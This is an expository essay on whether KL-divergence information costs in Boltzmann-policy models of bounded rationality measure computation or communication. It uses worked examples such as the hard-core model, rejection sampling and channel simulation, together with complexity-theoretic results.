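One example is a network of radio transmitters in which each interferes with at most d others, and two that interfere can't both be on. The utility is the number of transmitters on, and the default is uniform over the allowed combinations. The Boltzmann policy then chooses each allowed combination with probability proportional to exp(αk), where k is the number of transmitters on. Physicists call this the hard-core model and write λ for exp(α).

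The critical value is λc = (d−1)^(d−1) / (d−2)^d, where d is the maximum number of other transmitters that each one interferes with. If d is 3, λc is 4, so the critical α is ln 4, or 1.39. The critical α falls to 0.52 if d is 4 and 0.05 if d is 5.

At any fixed distance below the critical value, a random walk that updates one transmitter at a time produces good samples after about n log n updates. *Rapid Mixing at the Uniqueness Threshold* (2024) shows that polynomially many updates are enough at the critical value itself. *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on 𝑑-regular graphs*, by Sly and Sun, proves that above the critical value no polynomial-time program can approximate Z to within an arbitrarily small error for every network, unless randomised polynomial-time programs can solve every problem in NP. Even estimating Z to within a factor of e^(cn), for some constant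 c above zero, is NP-hard there.

The change has to do with how far one transmitter's influence reaches. Below the critical value, whether a transmitter is on has almost no effect on distant ones, but above it the effect can persist at any distance. In a network with two sides, where only transmitters on opposite sides interfere, a typical sample above the critical value has many more transmitters switched on in one side than in the other. A walk that updates one transmitter at a time must pass through extremely unlikely combinations to change the favoured side, which can take exponentially long.

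Sly and Sun's proof uses this obstacle to encode a problem that is NP-hard even to approximate closely. The problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The proof replaces each point with a copy of a two-sided transmitter network and connects the copies so that neighbouring ones tend to favour opposite sides. Each copy's favoured side then assigns its point to a group, and a good estimate of Z gives the number of links between the groups in the best division.

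Ju, Liu and Yin (2026), in *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition*, measure how quickly the difficulty grows. They write λ = (1 + δ)λc, so just past the critical point, δ is close to the amount by which α exceeds its critical value. In the worst case, the walk takes exp(nδ²/d) updates, up to a constant in the exponent and a polynomial factor, so doubling δ quadruples the exponent. They also prove that any method that improved this exponent by a fixed power, over a suitable range of δ, would lead to a similar improvement for satisfiability, so the long running time isn't just a weakness of this particular walk.

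Within one such network, α, the divergence and the worst-case sampling time all increase together, as the ranking reading requires. This agreement doesn't carry over from one network to another. With six interfering neighbours, λc is 3,125/4,096, or about 0.76. An α of zero corresponds to λ = 1, so the agent is already past the critical point before it departs from its default. Its divergence is then zero, yet no polynomial-time program can draw good samples from its policy in every such network, under the same assumption about NP. The theory treats acting on the default as requiring no computation, but here the default is itself hard to sample from.

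Not every problem has a critical point at which computing the policy becomes hard. Liu (2017), in *The Ising Partition Function*, notes that the ferromagnetic Ising model has a physical phase transition but no matching change in how hard Z is to approximate. The towns that want to match their neighbours are a case of this model, and they can sample their policy in polynomial time at any α.

The hard networks in Sly and Sun's proof are also worst cases, and a real network of transmitters might well be easier. Physicists expect fast sampling to continue for some way past the critical value in random networks, and *Rapid Mixing on Random Regular Graphs beyond Uniqueness* (2025) investigates how far it extends.

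### When the agent has to find its default too

So far the default has been fixed in advance. When the information cost is the mutual information, the default is the agent's own overall action frequencies. The formula is then circular, because the Boltzmann policy depends on those frequencies, which depend on the policy.

The usual solution is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework* (Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues, 2026) describes as two alternating steps. The first step computes the Boltzmann policy in every state, using a guess at the action frequencies as the default. The second step computes the action frequencies that this policy produces, which become the next guess.

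Suppose the ring road is the clear route on 80 per cent of mornings and the bridge on the other 20. Taking the clear route has a utility of 1, and α is again 1.95. Starting from equal frequencies, the share of trips on the ring road is 0.73 after one round, 0.81 after two and 0.85 after three. After seven rounds it is within 0.01 of its final value, 0.90, so the driver eventually takes the ring road more often than it is clear. Even after a report that the bridge is clear, the optimal policy picks the ring road with probability 0.56, because departing from a habit this strong incurs a large KL penalty.

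The program always approaches the best policy because the objective is concave, so it has no lower peaks to get stuck on. If the first guess is uniform, the shortfall in α times the objective, measured in bits, is at most log₂(number of actions) divided by the number of rounds. For the computer with 20 road signs, 2,000 rounds are therefore enough to reduce this shortfall to 0.01 bits or less.

The algorithm is slow because each round updates the probability of every action in every state. With 2²⁰ states and 2²⁰ actions, that is about 1.1 trillion numbers per round, unless the utilities have structure that splits the sum. Each state and each action takes only 20 bits to write down, so the work is exponential in the length of the input.

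Small changes to the cost can also remove the guarantee. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues add a penalty for the randomness that remains once the agent knows the state, because people respond more slowly when several actions are about equally likely. The objective is then no longer concave, and they expect that a similar algorithm, if one exists, would need several starting points to avoid poor solutions.

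### Decisions in sequence

The information cost sometimes makes a computation simpler. Take an agent that moves through a maze, pays an information cost for departing from a default of random steps, and collects a reward r(s) in each square s. The value of a square is its reward plus the free energy of the best next move:

v(s) = r(s) + (1/α) ln Σ Q(s′|s) exp(αv(s′))

Without the information cost, the logarithm would be a maximum over the neighbouring squares. Writing z(s) for exp(αv(s)) turns the equation into

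z(s) = exp(αr(s)) Σ Q(s′|s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in the unknown values z, so a program can solve it with standard methods for simultaneous equations, without searching over policies. Piray and Daw build their stored map on equations of this form.

A program can also handle a journey of fixed length by working backwards from the last step. A maze of 10 by 10 squares allows up to 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) journeys of 30 steps, and each contributes a term to Z. But many journeys pass through the same squares, so the program needs only one value per square per step, or 3,000 values.

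The saving depends on the number of states being small. If the agent's situation includes 30 yes-or-no facts, such as which of 30 doors it has already unlocked, each square of the maze corresponds to about a billion states. The equations are still linear, but there are more of them than most machines could store. Ordinary planning without an information cost has the same difficulty, and it is also easy when the agent needs only a single route through a small maze. Linearity is mainly useful for an agent that reuses its calculations.

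### Does it matter if the agent never uses the formula?

One could object that the agent doesn't have to do any of these calculations, because in the interruption model the free energy objective is only an outside observer's description of the agent. An agent could follow a Boltzmann policy without computing Z, just as a thrown ball follows a parabola without solving any equations.

This is a good answer to the hardness of calculating Z or a single probability, but not to the hardness of sampling. The observer describes how often the agent takes each action. If the description is true, anyone can sample from the Boltzmann policy by letting the agent run and noting what it does. The agent, together with whatever interrupts it, is then a sampling program and is subject to the limits on such programs. Under the usual assumption, no polynomial-time program samples well on every network in the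 transmitter problem past the critical point, so for any fast agent the description must be wrong on some networks.

For the workers and jobs, sampling takes polynomial time and the description could be true, but it would fit an unusual agent, one that computes the best policy for each penalty in turn. Halfway through, the manager's n³ algorithm instead has a good plan for about half the workers and no plan for the rest, and at the end it has the best assignment. An agent that sampled at one finite α after another, using the walk of Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda, would have a far larger bound on its running time than the manager's algorithm has.

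The observer also has a problem, because calculating how probable the agent's choice was under the theory requires Z. The observer can't estimate this probability by counting how often the agent picks each assignment, because with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities the agent may never pick the same one twice. But the observer can check a coarser statistic, such as how often worker 1 gets job 1, by comparing the agent's record with simulated samples at a chosen α.

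## Does counting samples turn KL divergence into a computational cost?

An agent can use rejection sampling to follow a Boltzmann policy exactly without calculating Z. It draws actions from its default, applies a random test to each, and takes the first that passes. This plausibly links the information cost to computation, because every draw takes work. Ortega and colleagues show that the logarithm of the expected number of draws is, apart from the factor 1/α, the decision complexity they derived from their three requirements.

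### Draw, test, repeat

The agent needs to know U*, the highest utility of any action. It draws an action a from the default Q and accepts it with probability exp(α(U(a) − U*)). If it rejects the action, it draws again.

The ring road is clear and has a utility of 1, and the other three routes have 0, so U* is 1. With α at 1.95, the driver always accepts the ring road and accepts any other route with probability exp(−1.95), or 0.142. On each draw, the driver draws and accepts the ring road with probability 0.25, and draws and accepts one of the other routes with probability 0.75 × 0.142, or 0.107. Otherwise, the driver draws again. The ring road makes up 70 per cent of the accepted draws, as the Boltzmann policy requires, and the driver needs 2.8 draws on average.

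The method works for any utilities, because an action's share of the accepted draws is proportional to Q(a) exp(αU(a)). Z doesn't appear in the program, but it determines how long the program runs. Each draw succeeds with probability Z / exp(αU*), so the expected number of draws is

E[N] = exp(αU*) / Z

Ortega and colleagues tried the method on a million options. They set the utilities by squaring a million evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and assigning the squares to the options at random. They ran the search 300 times at each value of α, with a uniform default. The number of options inspected rose roughly in proportion to α, while the average utility rose more and more slowly. The formula gives about 19 draws and an average utility of 0.89 when α is 10, and about 199 draws and an average utility of 0.99 when α is 100. An exhaustive search would inspect all million options to raise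 the utility by another 0.01.

Ten million options with the same spread of utilities would take no more draws, because the number of draws depends only on the proportion of options that pass. The agent can also inspect many options in parallel and act on any that passes. This is practical advice for a large, unsorted set of options, and it is close to Simon's idea of searching until an option is good enough.

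The method requires the agent to know U*. If its guess is too low, it may follow the wrong policy. If its guess is too high by an amount g, it needs exp(αg) times as many draws. A driver who guessed 2 instead of 1 would need about 20 draws instead of 2.8, although the policy and its divergence would be the same.

### What KL divergence leaves out of the count

The log density ratio of an action under the Boltzmann policy is αU(a) − ln Z. The KL divergence is the average of this under the policy, or αE[U] − ln Z, where E[U] is the policy's expected utility. The logarithm of the expected number of draws is αU* − ln Z. Subtracting one from the other gives, in nats,

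ln E[N] = D(P\*‖Q) + α(U\* − E[U])

The last term is never negative, so the divergence is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the count. For the driver, the divergence is 0.446 nats and the last term is 0.585 nats, which add up to 1.03, or ln 2.8. The derivation of decision complexity had the same split, with the KL divergence accounting for 0.643 of the 1.485 bits.

How much the last term matters depends on the utilities. Suppose a million options are equally likely under the default, one has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. Let α be ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. Then exp(α) is a million and Z is almost exactly 2. The Boltzmann policy chooses the best option with probability 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 evenly among the rest. Its divergence is 0.5 × ln(500,000) + 0.5 × ln(0.5), or about 6.2 nats. The agent needs 1,000,000/2, or about 500,000, draws, while exponentiating the divergence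 gives only about 500.

The last term is 6.9 nats here, which multiplies the count by 1,000. In the simulation with squared utilities it is close to 1 nat, so the true count is only about 2.7 to 3 times exp(D), where D is short for the divergence:

| Problem | α | KL divergence (nats) | exp(D) | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with four routes | 1.95 | 0.45 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| A million options, squared utilities | 10 | 1.9 | 6 | 19 |
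| A million options, squared utilities | 100 | 4.3 | 73 | 199 |
| A million options, 1,000 worth 1 and the rest 0 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 985 | 999 |
| A million options, one worth 1 and the rest 0 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 500 | 500,000 |

The last two rows have the same default, α and number of options, but the policy with the higher divergence needs about 500 times fewer draws. So the ranking reading fails even for the search procedure that was supposed to support it. The ranking reading does hold within a single problem, because the divergence and the number of draws both rise or stay the same as α increases.

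The missing term measures lost utility, which is also part of the free energy objective. The highest value of that objective falls short of U* by exactly (1/α) ln E[N], which for the driver is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53. The logarithm of the search effort therefore corresponds to the whole shortfall, not to the information cost. A modeller can't use the KL term to tell how much of the shortfall comes from searching and how much from settling for worse actions.

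### A price per doubling

If the divergence equaled the logarithm of the number of samples, each doubling of that number would increase the divergence by the same amount. Going from one sample to two would increase it as much as going from 500,000 to a million.

In the problem with one good option in a million, the penalty per bit is ln 2 / 13.8, or 0.05 units of utility. The Boltzmann policy has an expected utility of 0.5 and an information penalty of 0.45, so it scores 0.05, compared with one millionth for the default. If the penalty of 0.05 applied to each draw instead, a search with an even chance of gaining one unit would incur a penalty of about 25,000. If it applied to each doubling of the number of draws, the penalty would be 0.95, which is still more than the expected gain of 0.5, so the agent would do better not to search.

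A fixed penalty per draw also leads to different behaviour. Every draw has the same one-in-a-million chance of finding the good option, so the agent should keep drawing until it succeeds if the penalty is less than a millionth of a unit, and shouldn't start if it is more. A search that succeeds half the time is never better than both of these. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, which loses a fixed reward for each unit of time, would make the same all-or-nothing choice.

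Assuming a fixed amount of computation per bit would suit an agent that can halve its options in a single step, as when searching an alphabetical list. But that agent isn't drawing at random, so the number of random draws can't justify the assumption.

### The largest ratio, not the average one

The need for 500,000 draws extends beyond rejection sampling. Flamich (2024), in *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, considers every procedure that draws actions one at a time from the default, stops based on the draws so far, and outputs one of the drawn actions. If the output follows the target policy exactly, the average number of draws is at least the largest density ratio, the maximum of P(a)/Q(a) over all actions.

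In the proof, the agent makes k draws on average, so the good option turns up k/1,000,000 times on average. The agent can't choose it more often than it turns up, so k must be at least 500,000 for the agent to choose it with probability 0.5. Rejection sampling reaches this minimum, because exp(αU*)/Z is the density ratio of the best action.

KL divergence is the average log ratio, so one extreme ratio may hardly affect it. The obvious remedy is to let the agent's policy differ slightly from the target. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) ask how many draws the agent then needs. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions.

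Their method ignores actions whose density ratio exceeds a cap and runs rejection sampling on the rest, which takes about as many draws as the cap. If the average log ratio is D, the target puts little probability on actions whose log ratio is many times D, so a cap of exp(D/ε) is enough to keep the error at most ε, up to constants in the exponent. They also prove that, for some pairs of policies, no way of choosing among the draws does much better.

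The dependence on ε is severe. Suppose the target takes a certain action with probability 0.02 and the default takes it with probability one in 100 million. The target keeps the default's proportions among all other actions. The divergence is only 0.27 nats, and exp(0.27) is 1.3. To get within 0.01 of the target, the agent must take the rare action at least 1 per cent of the time. But it needs about a million draws from the default to have a 1 per cent chance of seeing that action once. Block and Polyanskiy build their lower bound from pairs like this one.

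If some error is allowed, the divergence can also overestimate the number of samples needed. Suppose the target gives probability 0.01 to an action whose default probability is 10⁻³⁰⁰, and otherwise follows the default. The divergence is then 6.9 nats, and exp(D) is about 950. But an agent that ignores this action gets within 0.01 of the target with a single draw from the default.

Some other divergences estimate the number of draws better than KL divergence does. One is Σ P(a)²/Q(a) − 1, which Gottwald and Braun's definition also allows as a cost. It gives more weight to extreme ratios of P(a) to Q(a) because it squares the target's probabilities. Block and Polyanskiy prove that, up to logarithmic factors, a number of draws equal to about this quantity divided by ε is enough. The quantity is about 250,000 for the problem with one good option and 997 for the problem with 1,000 good options,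 so it ranks the two correctly. It is therefore a better measure of random search than KL divergence, although it lacks the additivity that singled out KL divergence.

### When exp(KL) is the right number

The well-known result that gives exp(D) as the required sample size is about estimating averages. In importance sampling, a statistician draws from one distribution and weights each draw by its density ratio to estimate an average under another. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that about exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient for a good estimate in general, provided that the log density ratio is usually close to its average.

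We assume that each of the route's 30 junctions has one better turn. The default takes it with probability 0.5, and the driver's policy takes it with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0.368 nats per junction, or 11.04 in total. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule gives about exp(11.04), or 62,000, as the number of default routes needed to estimate the policy's average journey time. A standard calculation based on the variance of the weights would give 2.8 million.

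The rule is only approximate for 30 junctions. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.6 nats, so the figure could be too high or too low by a factor of almost 40. The divergence grows in proportion to the number of junctions, while the standard deviation grows only as the square root of that number, so the rule becomes more accurate on a logarithmic scale as the number of junctions increases.

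Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, apply the theorem to rare events and stress the same condition, that the threshold is informative only if the log ratio stays near its mean. The problem with one good option in a million doesn't meet this condition. Under the Boltzmann policy, the log ratio is 13.1 nats half the time and −0.7 nats the other half, so it is never near its mean of 6.2 nats, which is the KL divergence.

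Li and colleagues also identify a case in which the rule is exact. If the target is the default restricted to a set of outcomes with probability p, every outcome in the set has the same density ratio, 1/p. The divergence is then ln(1/p), and exp(D) is the expected number of draws until the first success. Ortega and colleagues started from this search model, but the rule is no longer exact when they move to Boltzmann policies, whose density ratios vary from action to action.

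The condition also helps an agent choose an action, not just estimate an average. If the log ratio stays close to D, Block and Polyanskiy's cap can be only a little above exp(D), and the agent still gets a good approximation to its policy. An exact sample of a whole route would still take 1.8³⁰, or about 46 million, draws on average.

### Searching where there is no need to search

The driver with 30 junctions can run rejection sampling at each junction separately, because the turns are independent. This takes 1.8 draws per junction, or 54 in all, and gives exactly the same policy as drawing 46 million complete routes. In this example, exp(D) is a good estimate for blind search because the turns are independent, but their independence also makes blind search unnecessary.

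The gap is just as wide in the earlier problem of assigning 20 workers to 20 jobs, where random sampling takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ draws to find the best assignment and the standard algorithm takes about 8,000 steps.

Sampling from a random policy can have shortcuts too. Suppose the default picks a number uniformly between 0 and 1,048,576, and the target is uniform on an interval of length 1 around a given number y. The divergence is 20 bits, and rejection sampling needs about a million draws. A program can instead draw one number uniformly between −½ and ½ and add it to y. *Universally Quantized Neural Compression* (Agustsson and Theis, 2020) uses a related trick to transmit such samples, with computation that grows linearly with the number of samples, not exponentially with the number of bits.

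The shortcut may also come from changing where the agent samples. Li and colleagues simulate a process with two variables, x and y, that random shocks push away from zero, and estimate the chance that x + 2y ends at 3 or more. At their lowest noise level, this probability is 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. Seeing the event once would take about 2 × 10²⁰² runs of the original process, in line with a divergence of 466 nats. They instead find the most likely way for the event to happen and draw samples near it, following the curved boundary between outcomes that count and outcomes that don't. For a fixed number of samples, the relative error of this method shrinks as the event gets rarer. The divergence between the target and the original default is still 466 nats, because neither distribution has changed.

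Including this kind of knowledge in the default, as Ortega and colleagues could propose in reply, is as circular as adding known rules to it. The divergence from the new sampling distribution is small, but someone first had to work out that distribution.

An agent can also use memory to reduce the number of samples it needs. Ortega and colleagues first describe their agent as drawing without replacement, so that it never inspects an option twice, although their proof uses independent draws. In the problem with one good option in a million, an agent that draws without replacement inspects about 368,000 options on average and chooses the good one with probability 0.63. Its policy is better than the one produced by independent draws and has a higher divergence (8.1 nats against 6.2), yet it takes fewer inspections. However, the agent must store one bit per option, or 125 kilobytes in total,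 to track what it has rejected, while ordinary rejection sampling needs to remember only the current option.

### The cost of each test

The number of draws measures running time only if each draw and each test takes little time. Ortega and colleagues state that they assume this in their simulation, where the agent can evaluate the utility of any option in a constant number of steps.

This assumption fails for the satisfiability policy. The default policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and a right answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is ln 99, or about 4.6, the Boltzmann policy answers correctly with probability 0.99, and rejection sampling needs 1.98 draws on average. But to accept or reject a "yes", the agent must know whether the formula is satisfiable, which is the question it was trying to answer. After one such test it knows the right answer, and further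 draws can only add mistakes. The expected number of draws is the same for a formula with 300 variables as for one with three. For the halting problem it is also about two, but no program can carry out the test in every case.

One way to make the sample count reflect the problem's difficulty is to describe the actions in more detail. If the agent proposes a setting of all 300 variables instead of just answering "yes", testing the proposal takes little computation. If only one setting works, the divergence rises to 300 bits and the expected number of draws to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The difficulty is then in the number of draws, which the theory can represent, rather than in the test.

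Counting samples does turn KL divergence into a computational cost, but it greatly overestimates that cost, because known algorithms for satisfiability take far fewer steps than trying settings at random. It also works only for satisfiable formulas, since a single setting can prove that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows an equally short proof for every unsatisfiable one. And the modeller has to choose a level of detail at which each test takes little computation, which requires knowing where the computation happens.

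Sequences of decisions have a similar problem, because the value of a first move depends on everything that follows. Ortega and colleagues partly solve it with a sampler that draws an entire sequence of moves and compares its total reward with a target, rather than working out a complete plan to test the first move. If α is the same at every step, this is ordinary rejection sampling applied to sequences.

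If α differs between steps, the sampler adjusts the number of successes it requires. Suppose α is three times as high for the first move as for later ones. The sampler should then accept a first move with a probability equal to the cube of the probability that a trial of the later moves succeeds. It can do this without calculating either probability, by running three separate trials and accepting only if all three succeed. This replaces a demanding calculation with more draws, possibly very many. If each trial succeeds one time in 100, all three succeed one time in a million.

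Drawing a sample from the default may also take a lot of computation. For the radio transmitters that each interfere with up to six others, an agent that follows its default needs only one sample, but no known method draws it quickly for every network.

### Can a better algorithm keep the cost low?

Rejection sampling takes a number of draws that is at least exponential in the divergence. If a general-purpose method could make better use of the target's description, so that running time grew only in proportion to the divergence or to some fixed power of it, then each bit would take a fixed number of seconds, or something close to it.

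Agustsson and Theis prove that no such method exists unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time with a limited kind of error. The program never outputs "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and it outputs "yes" at least half the time when the correct answer is "yes". Most complexity theorists believe RP is smaller than NP.

The lemma concerns an algorithm that receives a description of any target policy and any number of independent draws from the default. It must output an action whose distribution is within total variation distance 1/12 of the target. If RP ≠ NP, no such algorithm runs in time polynomial in the KL divergence of the target from the default.

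The proof uses restricted Boltzmann machines, a family of distributions over strings z of M bits. Each machine also has M hidden bits h, and the probability of z is proportional to the sum, over all settings of h, of exp(a·z + h·Az + b·h), where a and b are lists of M numbers and A is an M × M table. In 2010, Long and Servedio proved that, unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can turn every choice of a, b and A into an efficient program that samples within 1/12 of the right distribution.

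Agustsson and Theis let the default be uniform over the M-bit strings. Any target's divergence from this default is at most M bits, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the divergence would also run in time polynomial in M. In that time it could read only polynomially many draws from the default. Each draw is M fair coin tosses, so a randomised program could generate the draws itself. The algorithm would therefore be an efficient sampler of the kind that Long and Servedio ruled out.

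In this result, sampling is hard even though each acceptance test is fast and the divergence is at most M bits. A restricted Boltzmann machine is the Boltzmann policy for a uniform default, with α = 1 and a utility equal to the logarithm of the sum over h. That sum has 2ᴹ terms, but it factors into a product of M simple terms, so a program can compute the utility of any string in about M² steps.

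The lemma rules out a general sampler that takes a fixed time per bit, which would have to exist for the information cost to be measured in seconds. Some policies with a high divergence are still easy to sample, such as the interval around y, which takes a single addition. The lemma is consistent with the exponential conversion of Ortega and colleagues, and if anything it suggests that some faster-than-polynomial growth is unavoidable without special structure.

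### Black-box search with cheap tests

One part of the reply still holds. Suppose an agent can get options only by drawing them from its default, it must choose one it has drawn, and each draw and test takes a short, fixed time. If it follows its policy exactly, Flamich's theorem applies. The largest density ratio is at least exp(D), so the agent needs at least exp(D) draws on average. This version of the bound reading is correct, with expected search time as the resource.

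The bound becomes an equality when the policy is the default restricted to a set of acceptable options. Two examples are trying random combinations on a safe until it opens and picking straws from a disordered pile until one is long enough. For a Boltzmann policy with a finite α, the bound may be far too low, and its accuracy depends on how much the density ratio varies.

Few search methods meet these conditions for long. An agent that improves its last option through small changes, like the manager who swaps two workers' jobs, is no longer choosing among independent draws from the default, so the theorem sets no minimum on the number of options it must inspect.

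## Does KL divergence measure a communication limit instead?

Another defence of the information cost treats the path from an agent's sensors to its motors as the scarce resource. An agent with a fast computer can still be slow to act if little information gets through. Genewein and colleagues describe a decision-maker as a channel from states to actions. The channel's capacity must be at least the mutual information between state and action, written I below and measured in bits. They trace the idea to the cyberneticists Ross Ashby and Norbert Wiener. Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani later combined limits on perception with limits on action. Psychologists call a similar idea policy compression, in which people simplify their policy until it fits their capacity.

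*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a thesis that Tishby supervised, says capacity limits can also serve as "a proxy for computational limitations", but that is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

### What has to cross the link

Suppose a radio link connects the 20 road sensors to the 20 warning signs. Let S be the state of the roads, M everything the link delivers, and A the action at the signs. The signs' controller may toss coins, but it learns about the roads only through M. The information that M and A together give about S can be split in two ways:

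I(S; M) + I(S; A | M) = I(S; A) + I(S; M | A)

The bar means "for someone who already knows". For someone who knows M, the action reveals nothing more about the roads, so I(S; A | M) is zero. The last term can't be negative. It follows that I(S; A) ≤ I(S; M), which is the data-processing inequality. If the link carries at most C bits per second, it delivers at most Ct bits in t seconds, and so

t ≥ I(S; A) / C

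At 10 bits per second, copying 20 independent sensor readings to the signs takes at least 2 seconds, however fast the computers are. Interpreting KL divergence as a bound is correct here because the resource is transmission time. The bound doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, and it applies to every program the two computers could run.

The inequality holds at each bottleneck in a chain. If information can take several paths, their capacities add up. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a clinic that treats six equally common types of disease. Choosing the right treatment every time requires log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, but each component of the clinic can carry only 1.58 bits. An automatic test can narrow the six types to one of three pairs, which uses its full 1.58 bits, and a specialist who examines the patient can supply the remaining bit.

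Information that the receiver already has doesn't need to cross the link. If traffic jams often last overnight and the controller has stored yesterday's readings, it can partly predict today's. The bound then applies to the mutual information between state and action given those stored readings.

### Which default gives a valid bound?

Suppose the default gives one action a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the agent takes that action in every state. The divergence is 1,000 bits. Dividing it by 10 bits per second would give a minimum communication time of 100 seconds, but the controller could follow this policy with its radio switched off, because the action doesn't depend on the roads.

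For any default Q that ignores the state, the average divergence splits into two parts:

average D(P‖Q) = I(S; A) + D(F‖Q)

Here F is the agent's overall action frequencies. Only I(S; A) has to cross the link. The other part measures how far F is from the default, and it accounts for all 1,000 bits in this example.

The second part could be interpreted in terms of communication, but the message length would depend on the controller's code. A code designed for Q would give the rare action a codeword about 1,000 bits long. An engineer could give that action a short codeword instead, and every later message would be short.

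A default that depends on the state can instead make the divergence too low. If the default is to copy the sensors, an agent that copies them has a divergence of zero, but 20 bits must still cross the link for every decision. The capacity argument therefore supports using mutual information, which is the average divergence from the agent's own action frequencies, rather than divergence from whatever default a modeller chooses.

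### Sending a random action in a short message

A lower bound is more useful if some method comes close to it. For a deterministic policy, a computer at the sensors can work out the action and send its name, but randomised policies are less simple.

When the driver hears one of four equally likely reports and chooses the clear route with probability 0.7, I is 0.643 bits. Suppose a friend hears the report instead and phones the driver. The friend could choose a route with the same probabilities and name it, which takes 2 bits.

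The friend and the driver can shorten the average message if they share a list of random numbers. They use the list to decide whether to ignore the report, which they do with probability 0.4. In that case, the friend sends nothing and the driver uses the list to choose one of the four routes with equal probability. Otherwise, the friend names the clear route in 2 bits. The driver takes the clear route with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, as the policy requires, and the average message is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 bits.

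This is a case of channel simulation. In the general method, sender and receiver share a long list of actions drawn at random according to the agent's overall action frequencies. The sender, who knows the state, picks an entry using a rule that makes the chosen action follow the policy for that state. The sender transmits the entry's position, and the receiver looks up the action. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) compares this to a Renaissance cipher in which a card with holes reveals a message hidden in a text. In channel simulation, the sender cuts the holes to fit a text that already exists.

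For the best code, they give the following range for the average message length L:

I ≤ L ≤ I + 2 log₂(I + 1) + constant

If I is 20 bits, the upper end is 20 + 8.8, or 28.8 bits, plus the constant. *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding* (Hill, Alajaji and colleagues, 2026) reduces the extra term to log₂(I + 1) + 2.45 bits. Converting this result into an actual string of bits adds at most one more bit, so a 20-bit policy needs at most about 27.8 bits.

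Some of the excess is unavoidable. Flamich and Gündüz report that some policies need at least I + log₂(I + 1) − 1 bits, which is 23.4 bits when I is 20. The receiver has to know where each message ends, so if the length is unpredictable, the message must also convey its own length. Copying 20 sensors has no such overhead because every message is 20 bits long.

Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding*, replace mutual information with a measure that fits single messages more closely. For a given action, let w(ℓ) be the share of states in which the action's density ratio is at least ℓ. The functional information is the average over actions of

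−∫ w(ℓ) log₂ w(ℓ) dℓ

The shortest possible average message is at least this quantity and at most 2.45 bits more. For the driver, each route has a density ratio of 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 after one report and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 after the other three. So w is 1 up to ℓ = 0.4 and 1/4 from there to 2.8, and the integral is 2.4 × 1/4 × 2 = 1.2 bits. The friend's scheme is therefore the best possible for a single morning, and no code can average as little as 0.643 bits.

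So mutual information can rank two policies in the wrong order even for message length. Suppose another driver always takes the ring road after two of the reports and the bridge after the other two. This policy has higher mutual information than the first driver's (1 bit versus 0.643), but its messages are shorter (1 bit versus 1.2). The error is small, because mutual information determines message length up to a logarithm and a constant. It does not constrain running time nearly as tightly.

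### The sender's search

A short message can take a long time to find, because the sender has to go through the list until the selection rule gives an entry. By Flamich's theorem on sampling from a default, the sender examines on average at least as many entries as the largest density ratio, averaged over states. Flamich and Gündüz point out that this averaged ratio is at least 2 to the power of I. A 20-bit policy therefore takes at least a million entries on average, and a 100-bit policy at least 10³⁰, although the message for the 100-bit policy needs at most about 110 bits.

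The code of Hill and colleagues shortens the message but not the search. It runs ordinary rejection sampling, then encodes the accepted position more efficiently because the receiver can work out which entries were likely to be accepted. Agustsson and Theis proved that no general encoder can run in time polynomial in the divergence unless RP = NP.

The average search can be infinitely long even when I is small. Suppose an agent reads a gauge and sets a dial to the reading plus random noise. The reading and the noise are normally distributed, with standard deviations of √3 and 1. The mutual information is then ½ log₂(1 + 3), or 1 bit. For a reading of x, the largest density ratio is 2 exp(x²/6). That is 2 entries for a reading of zero and about 6,000 for a reading four standard deviations away. The number of entries grows exactly as fast as the probability density of the reading shrinks, so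 the average over all readings is infinite. Flamich and Gündüz observe that the average message length in this kind of example is still close to the best possible.

### Policies with fast codes

The dial has a much faster code, which builds on dithered quantisation, a method for uniform noise. Suppose first that the noise is uniform between −½ and ½. Sender and receiver share a random number u from the same range. The sender adds u to the reading, rounds to the nearest whole number and sends the result. The receiver subtracts u. If the reading is 3.3 and u is 0.4, the sender rounds 3.7 to 4 and the receiver sets the dial to 3.6. If u is −0.2, the sender rounds 3.1 to 3 and the receiver sets the dial to 3.2. Over many values of u, the setting is spread evenly within half a unit of the reading, as the policy requires. The average message length is within a constant of I, and the sender does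 a few additions instead of a search.

Flamich and Gündüz describe how Hegazy and Li extended this to other noise with a single peak. Normal noise, for example, is the same as uniform noise with a random width. The two parties draw the width from their shared numbers, rescale the reading by it, and then round as before. With this code, the sender for the 1-bit dial policy does only a little arithmetic, whereas searching the list would take infinitely long on average.

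Flamich developed codes for one-dimensional policies whose density ratio has a single peak. These codes repeatedly split the range and discard the parts that can't contain the right entry. Their running time grows with the logarithm of the largest density ratio rather than the ratio itself. For a ratio of a million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20.

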